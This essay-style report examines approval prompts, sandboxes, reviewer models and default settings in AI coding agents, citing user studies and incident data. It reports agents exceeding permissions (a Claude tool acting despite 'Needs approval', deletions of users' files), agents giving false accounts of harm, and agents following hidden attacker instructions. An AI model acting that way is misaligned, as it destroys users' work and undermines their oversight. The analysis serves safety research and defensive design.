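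Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it.

The result may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product that answers prompts automatically. Still, the experiment measured what matters, which is how often people catch dangerous commands, and the testers missed so many that real users could do several times better and still miss a lot of them.

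Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, a decline that fits the research on habituation. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or not cared about the code. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue but wouldn't solve these other problems.

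Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Experienced users seem to intervene when something looks wrong. That requires enough technical knowledge to recognise a problem, so a newcomer who does the same takes on the risk but is less able to catch mistakes.

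People do respond critically to some approval requests. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. Many users probably reject a plan because they wanted a different result, not because they spotted a danger. But they can compare a plan with what they asked for, which is hard to do with a single command from the middle of a task.

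### How software practitioners decide

The practitioners in Salerno's study understand agents better than most people, yet many of them don't read permission requests carefully. After the interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse.

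However, about 77% of them said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. 69% were less likely to allow deletion than other actions, and 23% said they would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, asks the agent to explain deletion requests and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. This interviewee also keeps backups and uses Git, which stores earlier versions of files.

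This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on recognising which requests involve deletion. Someone who thinks the `find` command only searches won't know to look more closely. It also works less well under pressure. One interviewee said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

### When prompts use plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment, run in August, that partly tests whether prompts in ordinary language would solve most of this. In it, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping.

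The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, so nobody had to interpret a command.

Yan compared three ways of supervising the assistant. One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group reviewed only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, after a model had allowed the other eight, which were necessary. A third group set a policy first, choosing "allow", "ask" (send the participant a prompt) or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

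People who answered every prompt blocked 60% of the overreach, those who shared the work with a model blocked 54%, and those who wrote a policy blocked 40%. The difference between answering every prompt and writing a policy remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference between sharing the work and writing a policy did not.

The policies failed mainly because they left most decisions to prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the resulting prompts described. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. The table shows how often people approved each action when prompted.

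| Action beyond the task | Answered every prompt | Shared the work with a model | Had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
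| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow", so the groups are not quite comparable, but this can't explain the whole difference. Thirty-one of the 35 policy writers chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had all refused it, 54% of the policy writers would have approved, compared with 32% of those who answered every prompt. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment cannot show why they approved more. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well an arrangement protects them.

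Not all overreach is harmful, and many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight. Deleting the timesheet is a clearer case of harm. Nobody had asked the assistant to do it, and the prompt described a permanent deletion in plain words, yet 35% of those who answered every prompt approved it. Plain language makes a prompt easier to understand, but people still have to compare the action with the task and care whether they match.

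Participants also had unusually good reasons to stay alert, because more than a third of the assistant's actions went beyond the task and the session took about 11 minutes. A real user might see one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones over several weeks, and would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful ones. But people may take more care with their own money and files than participants did in a simulation.

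### Removing prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary. If an agent can only affect one folder and a few network addresses, its harness can let it work there without asking about each command. Isolation also changes how people feel about the remaining prompts. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

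Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. On systems that support Cursor's sandbox, about a third of requests ran inside it.

These figures don't show which sandbox is better, because Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff and Cursor counted interruptions to agents in its own product. Cursor also doesn't explain how it compared the two kinds of agent, which may have been doing different work. Both products mainly serve people who write software, and much of that work happens inside one project folder. An office worker's task may involve email, a calendar and several websites, so the agent would probably need to leave the sandbox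 more often.

If a sandbox did remove 84% of the prompts in a session that would otherwise have had 100, the user would answer 16 and never reach the stage at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. But even early on, those testers caught only about 17%, so most of the safety has to come from what the sandbox prevents rather than from better answers to the remaining prompts.

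The sandbox also removes prompts for some actions that can do harm. The `find` command would run without a prompt if it affected only the workspace, so a backup becomes more important. According to Betts and colleagues, the remaining prompts are about leaving the sandbox, most often to reach the internet. A newcomer may find a prompt about an unfamiliar web address no easier to answer than one about a command. Developers who run several agents at once also have to switch between tasks to answer prompts, which makes the fatigue worse.

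### Letting a second model answer

A second AI model can answer most of the remaining prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate model considers the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or refuses the action. OpenAI keeps this job separate because it trains the main agent to finish tasks, which can lead the agent to treat a boundary like any other obstacle.

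The developers illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewing model considered the other 720 and approved 713 of them.
- It refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of these refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The exact proportions depend on the task and the sandbox's settings, and OpenAI's staff are not typical users. But the snapshot shows how the two methods work together, with the sandbox handling most actions and the reviewer handling most of the exceptions. It also helps in interpreting the 93% figure, because if the reviewer judged these requests correctly, a perfectly careful person would have approved 99% of them.

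Claude Code's version, called auto mode, doesn't depend on a sandbox. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review. For the rest, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the contents so that instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

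In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and may give Claude different work. Reviewing models can make mistakes and be misled, so a sandbox is still necessary to limit the damage when they approve something harmful.

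Another drawback of automatic review is that people may not know when it is happening. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that these products tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. For instance, when Michael and Roesner set a tool in Claude to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and wrote afterwards that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool completely. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without the approval that its chat mode required. Codex was clearer because automatic review had a separate setting, which was off by default.

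An email draft is harmless, and a prompt for every draft would add to prompt fatigue. But an office worker who selects "Needs approval" will reasonably believe that the agent does nothing without their agreement, and so may give it access to more accounts.

However good the reviewer is, a few decisions will still reach the user, and these will often be the difficult ones. In Yan's experiment, some participants shared the work with a model. The model correctly passed every case of overreach to them, and they approved 46% of these cases. Identifying a risky action does little good if the user then allows it without understanding why it is risky.

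The remaining prompts therefore need to supply the information that the `find` command lacked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt explain whether and how an action can be undone. For the office worker, the harness could first run only the search part of the command, count the files and ask, "Permanently delete 212 files from your Tax Returns folder? You can't restore them from the bin." It could also offer to show the list or move the files to the bin instead. None of these studies tested a prompt like that, but the worker could at least answer the question.

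## What defaults predict about adoption

Most of the protection has to come from the sandbox, which works only while it is on. A default setting applies unless the user changes it, so the company that supplies the harness decides whether people who never open the settings have a sandbox.

### Why people keep defaults

Changing a default takes effort. To turn on Claude Code's sandbox, a person has to know that it exists, find the command and, on Linux, install two packages. If the sandbox were already on and working, the same person would have it without doing anything, and turning it off would take some effort.

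People also read a default as a recommendation from someone more knowledgeable. A newcomer who finds the sandbox off may reasonably conclude that ordinary users don't need it. Some companies make the recommendation explicit. Cursor's *Run Modes*, part of the code editor's manual, calls Auto-review mode the safest useful setup for most people. In this mode, shell commands run in a sandbox when they can, and a second model reviews other actions. Cursor also began showing users an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint about a June 2026 version, Boudreaux objected that the checkbox changed the setting everywhere without proper consent. The reply on Cursor's forum called it "an intentional nudge". People may trust a recommendation less if they feel it was applied without their knowledge.

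The last reason is that people judge changes against the default, and losses usually feel larger than gains of the same size. People who start with full access will notice what the sandbox takes away, such as a program's ability to connect, while those who start inside the sandbox are more likely to see turning it off as giving up protection.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect of defaults was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group.

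For a yes-or-no choice, d is easier to understand as a change in percentages. Suppose 20% of people would turn on a sandbox that was off by default. With a standard conversion, an effect of 0.68 means about 46% would have it on if it were on by default. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 40% to 53%.

That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual studies varied much more. Most found that defaults worked, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

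The average of 0.68 is probably too high, because researchers publish striking results more often than disappointing ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies, and the average effect fell to d = 0.04, which is close to zero. But that collection mixed defaults with reminders, labels and other attempts to influence choices, and the evidence on the group that included defaults was inconclusive. The correction is therefore only weak evidence that defaults do nothing, though it is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast.

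A sandbox also differs from most of the choices in these studies. A person who accepts a default pension contribution may not think about it again for years, but a user notices a sandbox every time it blocks something and has a new reason to switch it off. Cases in which a company changed a security setting for millions of people are a closer comparison.

### What happened when companies changed the setting

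Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after a password. Google offered it as an option for years, but in January 2018 the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people. Google reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among them.

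The rise in enrolment is hard to explain by anything except the default. It is less certain that the default caused the fall in compromised accounts, because this was not a controlled experiment. Google also started with accounts that were ready for the change, such as those with a phone number already attached, so most of these people could keep signing in almost as before. If Google had enrolled people without a working phone, it would have locked some of them out, and many of the rest would have looked for a way to opt out.

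In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and attackers had long used them to infect computers. Office had already disabled macros by default, but it showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button, so users could run them with one click. Microsoft replaced that bar with a red one that had no such button. To run the macro, a user now had to open the file's properties and tick a box to unblock it.

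The security company Proofpoint (2022) reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using other formats, such as disk images and shortcut files, rose by nearly 175%. Much of this happened before the new default had reached most users, so many attackers were probably reacting to Microsoft's announcements. The figures don't measure how many people unblocked a macro they needed. Microsoft paused the change in July 2022 after customers complained, then resumed it later that month with clearer instructions.

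Apple went further and made sandboxing a requirement. Since June 2012, any new app sold in the Mac App Store has had to run in Apple's sandbox. Developers who sell through their own websites can choose whether to use it, and some left the store to keep that choice. In 2014 the software company Panic released version 2.5 of its web editor Coda outside the store because of the sandbox. Bare Bones Software withdrew its text editor BBEdit from the store the same year.

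Apple later made the sandbox more flexible, and both companies returned to the store, with Panic's file-transfer program Transmit in 2018 and BBEdit in 2019. Panic said the sandboxed Transmit could do nearly everything the unsandboxed version could, and it kept selling the unsandboxed version on its own site. Apple required every new app in the store to use the sandbox, but some developers left when it stopped their products from working.

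A sandbox that stays on may still allow a great deal. Flatpak and Snap, two systems for distributing Linux apps, normally run each app in a sandbox, which Flatpak creates with bubblewrap. In *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*, Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022) examined 283 apps available in both and found that 90.1% of the Snap versions but only 58.3% of the Flatpak versions couldn't tamper with their own sandbox. For instance, an app with write access to the whole home folder can change the file where Flatpak stores the user's permission settings.

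The packagers of these apps had often tried to grant as little access as possible. But the Flatpak and Snap versions of the same app frequently had different permissions, with one allowed to read files that the other couldn't. Both systems made sandboxing nearly automatic, but users then depended on the packager's judgement about what each app needed, and they couldn't tell from the label "sandboxed" how good that judgement was.

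### The defaults in current harnesses

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, September 2026) compared six harnesses. Two of them, Codex and Cursor, had a sandbox on by default, and both offered to rerun commands outside the sandbox if they failed inside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code's Copilot agent had sandboxes that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

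One entry in that comparison, Gemini CLI, was out of date for most individual users before the paper appeared. Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026. The best available evidence on its replacement's default is a post on a personal blog, Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*. It explains how to switch the sandbox on, which suggests that the sandbox is off by default.

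GitHub's Copilot app, which is separate from Visual Studio Code, has a local sandbox that is off unless a company's settings require it, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. OpenClaw's *Configuration* also lists "off" as the default. For Codex, the latest description is in OpenAI's Chinese-language guide, *权限* ("Permissions").

| Harness | Sandbox if the user changes nothing | Source and date |
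|---|---|---|
| Codex | On with fallback | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Cursor | On with fallback | Cursor, November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Off | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Visual Studio Code with Copilot | Off | Zhong and colleagues, September 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot app | Off unless an employer requires it | GitHub, August 2026 |
| Antigravity CLI | Probably off | Vayghan, May 2026 |
| OpenCode | No sandbox | Zhong and colleagues, September 2026 |
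| OpenClaw | Off | OpenClaw, September 2026 |

Two harnesses with the same entry can offer different protection. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor's default allows connections to nearly 100 addresses and groups of addresses, including github.com and every site under googleapis.com, and stolen files could be sent to some of them. Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the workspace by default. On 1 October it added a mode that asks first, but users have to choose it.

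A sandbox can also be on without fully enforcing its policy. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that earlier versions of Codex on Linux and Windows silently allowed access to a path when the sandbox could not work out whether its policy permitted it. Since version 0.150.0, Codex has blocked such paths.

The fallback makes these defaults resemble Office's old yellow bar, because it offers a way around the protection just when the user is most frustrated. It then matters who approves the rerun. Codex asks the user unless they have turned on automatic review. In Cursor's recommended mode, a reviewing model checks the rerun first. Claude Code offers the same kind of retry once its sandbox is on, but if the user has already created a rule allowing a command, that rule also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" for a command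 that was safe inside the sandbox could easily miss this.

OpenAI has made its opt-out, full access, harder to find in the ChatGPT desktop app. The permissions menu always includes the option that asks for approval, but it shows full access only after the user enables it in the app's settings. The user must then still select it, so a newcomer can't turn on full access with one hurried click. Microsoft did something similar when it removed the "Enable Content" button.

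OpenAI's recommendation also depends on the folder. When Codex starts, it recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder uses Git or a similar tool, and read-only access otherwise. This is sensible because a person without stored versions can't easily undo a bad edit. But a lawyer who opens a folder of ordinary documents is then advised to use a setting that requires the agent to get permission even to correct a page number.

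Companies have been changing their approval defaults faster than their sandbox defaults. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users in May 2026. On 20 August OpenAI removed a Codex option that asked users for approval before running commands that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. Auto mode doesn't turn on Claude Code's sandbox, so a new user on one of these plans starts with automatic review and no operating-system limit on shell commands.

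Employers can replace a default with a rule. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI lets its own staff use Codex only in its read-only and workspace modes. GitHub (2026) lets companies enforce Copilot's sandbox through the software they use to manage employees' computers. Freelancers and hobbyists have no employer to set such a rule, so the default matters most for them.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a powerful agent that spread quickly with its sandbox off. It reached more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026). Stars are similar to bookmarks, so they indicate how much attention it attracted rather than how many people use it. People send it instructions through ordinary messaging apps, so they can use it every day without seeing a command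 line.

OpenClaw's default settings were suited to an expert owner. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, a security company's profile from June 2026, found that by default OpenClaw ran commands directly on the owner's computer, with the owner's access and without asking for approval. A bad command could therefore reach the owner's files unchecked. Both Adversa AI and Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's built-in defences succeeded only 17% of the time. Sandbox escapes were among the hardest attacks to stop, so turning on the sandbox would have helped but not solved the whole problem.

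In January 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. The link made OpenClaw connect to the attacker's server and send the token that proves who its owner is. With the token, the attacker could run any program on the owner's computer. A sandbox might have limited the damage, although an attacker with full control of the agent may also be able to change its settings.

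According to Zheng and colleagues, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in March 2026 that other owners had left hundreds of OpenClaw control panels reachable from the public internet, where they were leaking passwords and access keys. This is good evidence that the problem was real, but it doesn't show how common it was. An internet scan finds only computers that answer from outside, so it misses agents behind a home router. It can also count one computer twice if its address changes, or include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Nobody knows how many people were running OpenClaw at the time, so "hundreds" can't be turned into a percentage.

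Counts of malicious add-ons are even less settled. OpenClaw's users can extend it with skills, packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace. Adversa AI cites one audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and another that found 1,184 among nearly 50,000, or about 2%. The audits covered different collections and may have used different definitions. Zheng and colleagues describe an analysis of 67,453 skills with three scanning tools. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and 0.69% by all three. Even the lowest plausible rate is worrying for someone who installs dozens of skills and runs them with full access.

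Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for people who could not act on warnings like these. They argue that non-technical users may not know a risk exists, may not be able to find out what to do about it, or may not be able to follow the instructions they find. The guide explains seven risks in plain language and gives steps for each. The team also built Aegis4All, a skill that checks OpenClaw's settings, applies rules to the agent's behaviour and helps the user repair problems, and tested it on several platforms.

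Automating the repairs should help with the last obstacle, because the user no longer has to edit settings by hand. But a person still has to hear about the guide, believe that it matters and install one more skill from the internet. The guide also cites an analysis of 435,207 public posts by non-experts, who often asked for help with security and privacy problems and mostly struggled to solve them alone. The people most likely to find the guide already suspect that something is wrong, while a safe default would also have reached everyone else.

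OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default in September 2026. Turning it on normally requires Docker, and the Docker sandbox has no network access unless the user changes that setting. On some Ubuntu computers, using this sandbox with Codex can cause an error such as "bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied" before any command runs. So a cautious beginner goes from an agent that can do everything to one that can't look up a train time or doesn't start. Changing the default to "on" without fixing these problems would expose every new user to them.

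### When a default will last

These cases support the prediction that a default raises the use of isolation only while ordinary tasks succeed under it. Most people will leave a default sandbox on if they can finish their usual work in it, including many who would never have turned it on themselves. If their usual work fails, they will loosen the sandbox's restrictions or switch it off, and the default will have delayed that choice by a few days or weeks.

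Anthropic reported in August 2026, just before it changed Claude Code's default, that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. The figure counts sessions rather than people, and some of those sessions may have run inside a container, where skipping prompts is less dangerous. Still, 25% is a large share for a setting that users have to seek out, and the most likely reason is that the prompts interrupt them often.

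Sandboxes are under the same pressure. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands push people to disable the sandbox entirely. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a software company's advice to programmers, recommends the smaller concession of opening the sandbox to every Unix socket on the computer, because otherwise Claude can't run the tests for a web application. makandra considers the risk acceptable, since the alternative is to run more commands with no sandbox. That may be reasonable for engineers who understand the risk, but somebody who copies the setting from a web page could give an agent control of Docker without realising.

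Ordinary work is also different for people who are not engineers. Cursor's default list of allowed addresses includes many sites where programmers download code, so a programmer can often work all day without a network prompt. The list has few of the sites an office worker would need to get a supplier's price list or a government form. A company that copied these defaults into an agent for office work might see good results among its own engineers but find that its customers turn the sandbox off.

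A company could test the prediction by turning the sandbox on for a random half of its new users and recording which commands the sandbox blocks. After three months, it could compare how many people in each half still have a sandbox that limits the agent to the files and addresses it needs. Counting every sandbox that is still on would overstate adoption, because some users will have loosened theirs until it restricts almost nothing. If the prediction is right, the default will make a large difference among people whose first tasks succeeded and very little among those whose tasks kept failing. If people in these two groups keep the sandbox equally often, the prediction is wrong, and suppliers could turn on strict sandboxes without first making everyday work fit inside them.

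## Why people widen or switch off isolation

Older research on security suggests that careful people loosen sandboxes, as well as careless ones. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that many precautions take more effort than they save. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that people have only limited effort to give to security of any kind.

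### Whether the effort pays

Suppose an attack affects 1% of people each year, and each victim spends 10 hours dealing with it. That averages six minutes per person per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each person more than a second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Herley argued that a precaution is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is how much the precaution reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming one. Security experts tend to talk about H alone, as if the worst case were the usual one. Herley's main example was the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so if each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365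 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss.

Herley's argument is strong against daily chores that prevent small losses. It is weaker for agents, because the losses can be much larger and the user usually bears them. In 2009 American banks refunded most of the money that customers lost to online fraud, but a refund cannot restore a deleted folder. Herley also acknowledged that for most attacks there was no good data on how many people became victims. So his argument shows that ignoring security advice can be sensible, but not that people ignore it because they have judged the risk correctly.

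The same test applies to approval prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a freelancer answers 40 prompts a day at 10 seconds each and works 240 days a year. Answering them takes about 27 hours a year. If the freelancer's time is worth $50 an hour, the prompts must prevent about $1,330 of expected loss each year to be worth answering.

If the freelancer has a good backup, recovering from a bad deletion might take one working day, worth $400. The prompts would have to prevent more than three such deletions a year to justify their cost. If the files can't be recovered and the freelancer has to spend 400 hours redoing the work, the deletion costs $20,000, and preventing one every 15 years would be enough.

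However, a prompt prevents a loss only if the user refuses the dangerous command, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The last column of the table shows how often a freelancer with the same refusal rate would have to face a destructive command for the prompts to be worth the time they take.

| Cost of one loss | Losses the prompts must prevent | Destructive commands that must come up |
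|---|---|---|
| $400, with a backup | 3.3 a year | About 25 a year |
| $20,000, without a backup | One every 15 years | One every 2 years |
| $100,000, without a backup | One every 75 years | One every 10 years |

A freelancer with a backup therefore has little reason to read every prompt to prevent deletions, though a backup doesn't protect against leaked secrets. Without a backup, whether reading every prompt is worthwhile depends on how often agents try something ruinous, which nobody knows. A sandbox that removed 84% of the prompts, as Anthropic's did among its own staff, would reduce their cost to about $210 a year. On these figures, a sandbox is much better value than prompts, as long as it doesn't create other work.

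### Why rare losses are hard to judge

Suppose the freelancer's real chance of an unrecoverable loss is 10% a year. After two years, 81% of people in that position will have answered about 19,000 prompts and lost nothing. Their experience will suggest that the prompts are a waste of time. If they did refuse a harmful command, they probably never found out what it would have done. The other 19% will have learned that the prompts matter, but only after losing their files.

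Herley argued that users understand the real risks better than the experts who advised them. That is plausible for small, common losses, which most people have suffered or seen a colleague suffer. But people who judge by experience will dismiss a rare loss just as confidently when it is ruinous as when it is trivial.

The average loss is also a poor guide for someone who could not recover from a large one. People buy home insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because a fire would ruin them. A freelancer whose whole income depends on one folder has a similar reason to protect it more than the expected loss alone would justify.

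### A limited supply of effort

Beautement and colleagues asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended on the drawbacks and benefits they saw for themselves and for the company. Because employees' willingness to comply limits what security measures can achieve, the researchers proposed that managers budget it as they would money.

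Sasse explained in a later talk, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that perceived effort matters more than measured effort and accumulates from one task to the next. It includes the effort of failing at a task, waiting, and starting again after an interruption. A 10-second prompt that makes someone lose their train of thought may therefore feel much longer, and 27 hours a year may be an underestimate.

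If people have a compliance budget, they may read a worthwhile prompt at nine in the morning but click through the same prompt at four, after two password changes and a blocked download. Under Herley's calculation, people weigh each precaution separately, so they would give the prompt the same attention at both times. Approval fatigue fits the compliance budget better, but 17 interviews can't show how large the budget is or how quickly people use it up.

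People who lose patience with an official security measure may still care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. When an official measure got in the way of their work, some security-minded employees invented their own substitute, often without the security team knowing. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they were probably more conscientious than their colleagues, or wanted to seem so. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that people can break a security rule and still care about security.

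Instead of approving each action, some of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave their agents blanket approval but kept credentials, certain tools or sensitive code off limits. One interviewee, who sometimes bypassed permissions altogether, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the accompanying survey, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand. However, 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

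Engineers who switch off a protection may be safer with their own substitute than with prompts they don't read. A lawyer or teacher who switches off the same protection has fewer ways to replace it. They can keep a backup, but they may not know how to check what an agent changed.

### What went wrong in 290 cases

Zhong and colleagues, whose comparison of harness defaults appeared earlier, also did the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. They collected 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. GitHub's pages for reporting software problems supplied 205 of the reports, social media 31, product forums 25, blogs 18 and the US government's database of security flaws 11. The reports covered 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini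 (32) and Copilot (28).

The researchers read 100 reports to develop a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

In the 207 incidents and attacks, agents overwrote or otherwise damaged files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor way to find out whether a task went well.

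Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. The user lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to repair. Some of these users were doing ordinary office work. One had asked Claude Code to reorganise folders, and it deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. Another lost 110 sensitive legal documents when Claude Cowork copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud service can leave on a computer, then deleted the originals. Cowork's VM didn't prevent this because the agent had permission to change that folder.

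The researchers traced causes in all 290 reports to the model, the harness and the user. Many reports had several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | It took an action the user didn't intend | 130 |
| | It didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | It followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
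| | Limits on built-in tools didn't apply to shell commands | 77 |
| | A filter checked a command's wording, not its effects | 52 |
| | The sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 |
| User (105) | They had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| | They approved a prompt that didn't show the effects | 31 |

The harness contributed to more reports than the model did, so better models alone would not have prevented many of these cases. In 28 reports, for example, the harness dropped the user's instruction when it shortened a long conversation, so the model could not follow it.

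Filters failed because an agent can do the same thing in many ways. If a harness blocks `rm`, the agent can still delete files with a line of Python. A sandbox doesn't have this problem, but in the 41 cases of sandbox misfit, some sandboxes blocked legitimate work and others let the agent delete project files or leak credentials inside the boundary.

Most of the 80 cases of automatic approval involve an older kind of product, in which users let every action run without any check, so they provide little evidence about newer modes in which a second model reviews the actions. The 31 uninformative prompts included long commands as well as short ones such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever that file contains.

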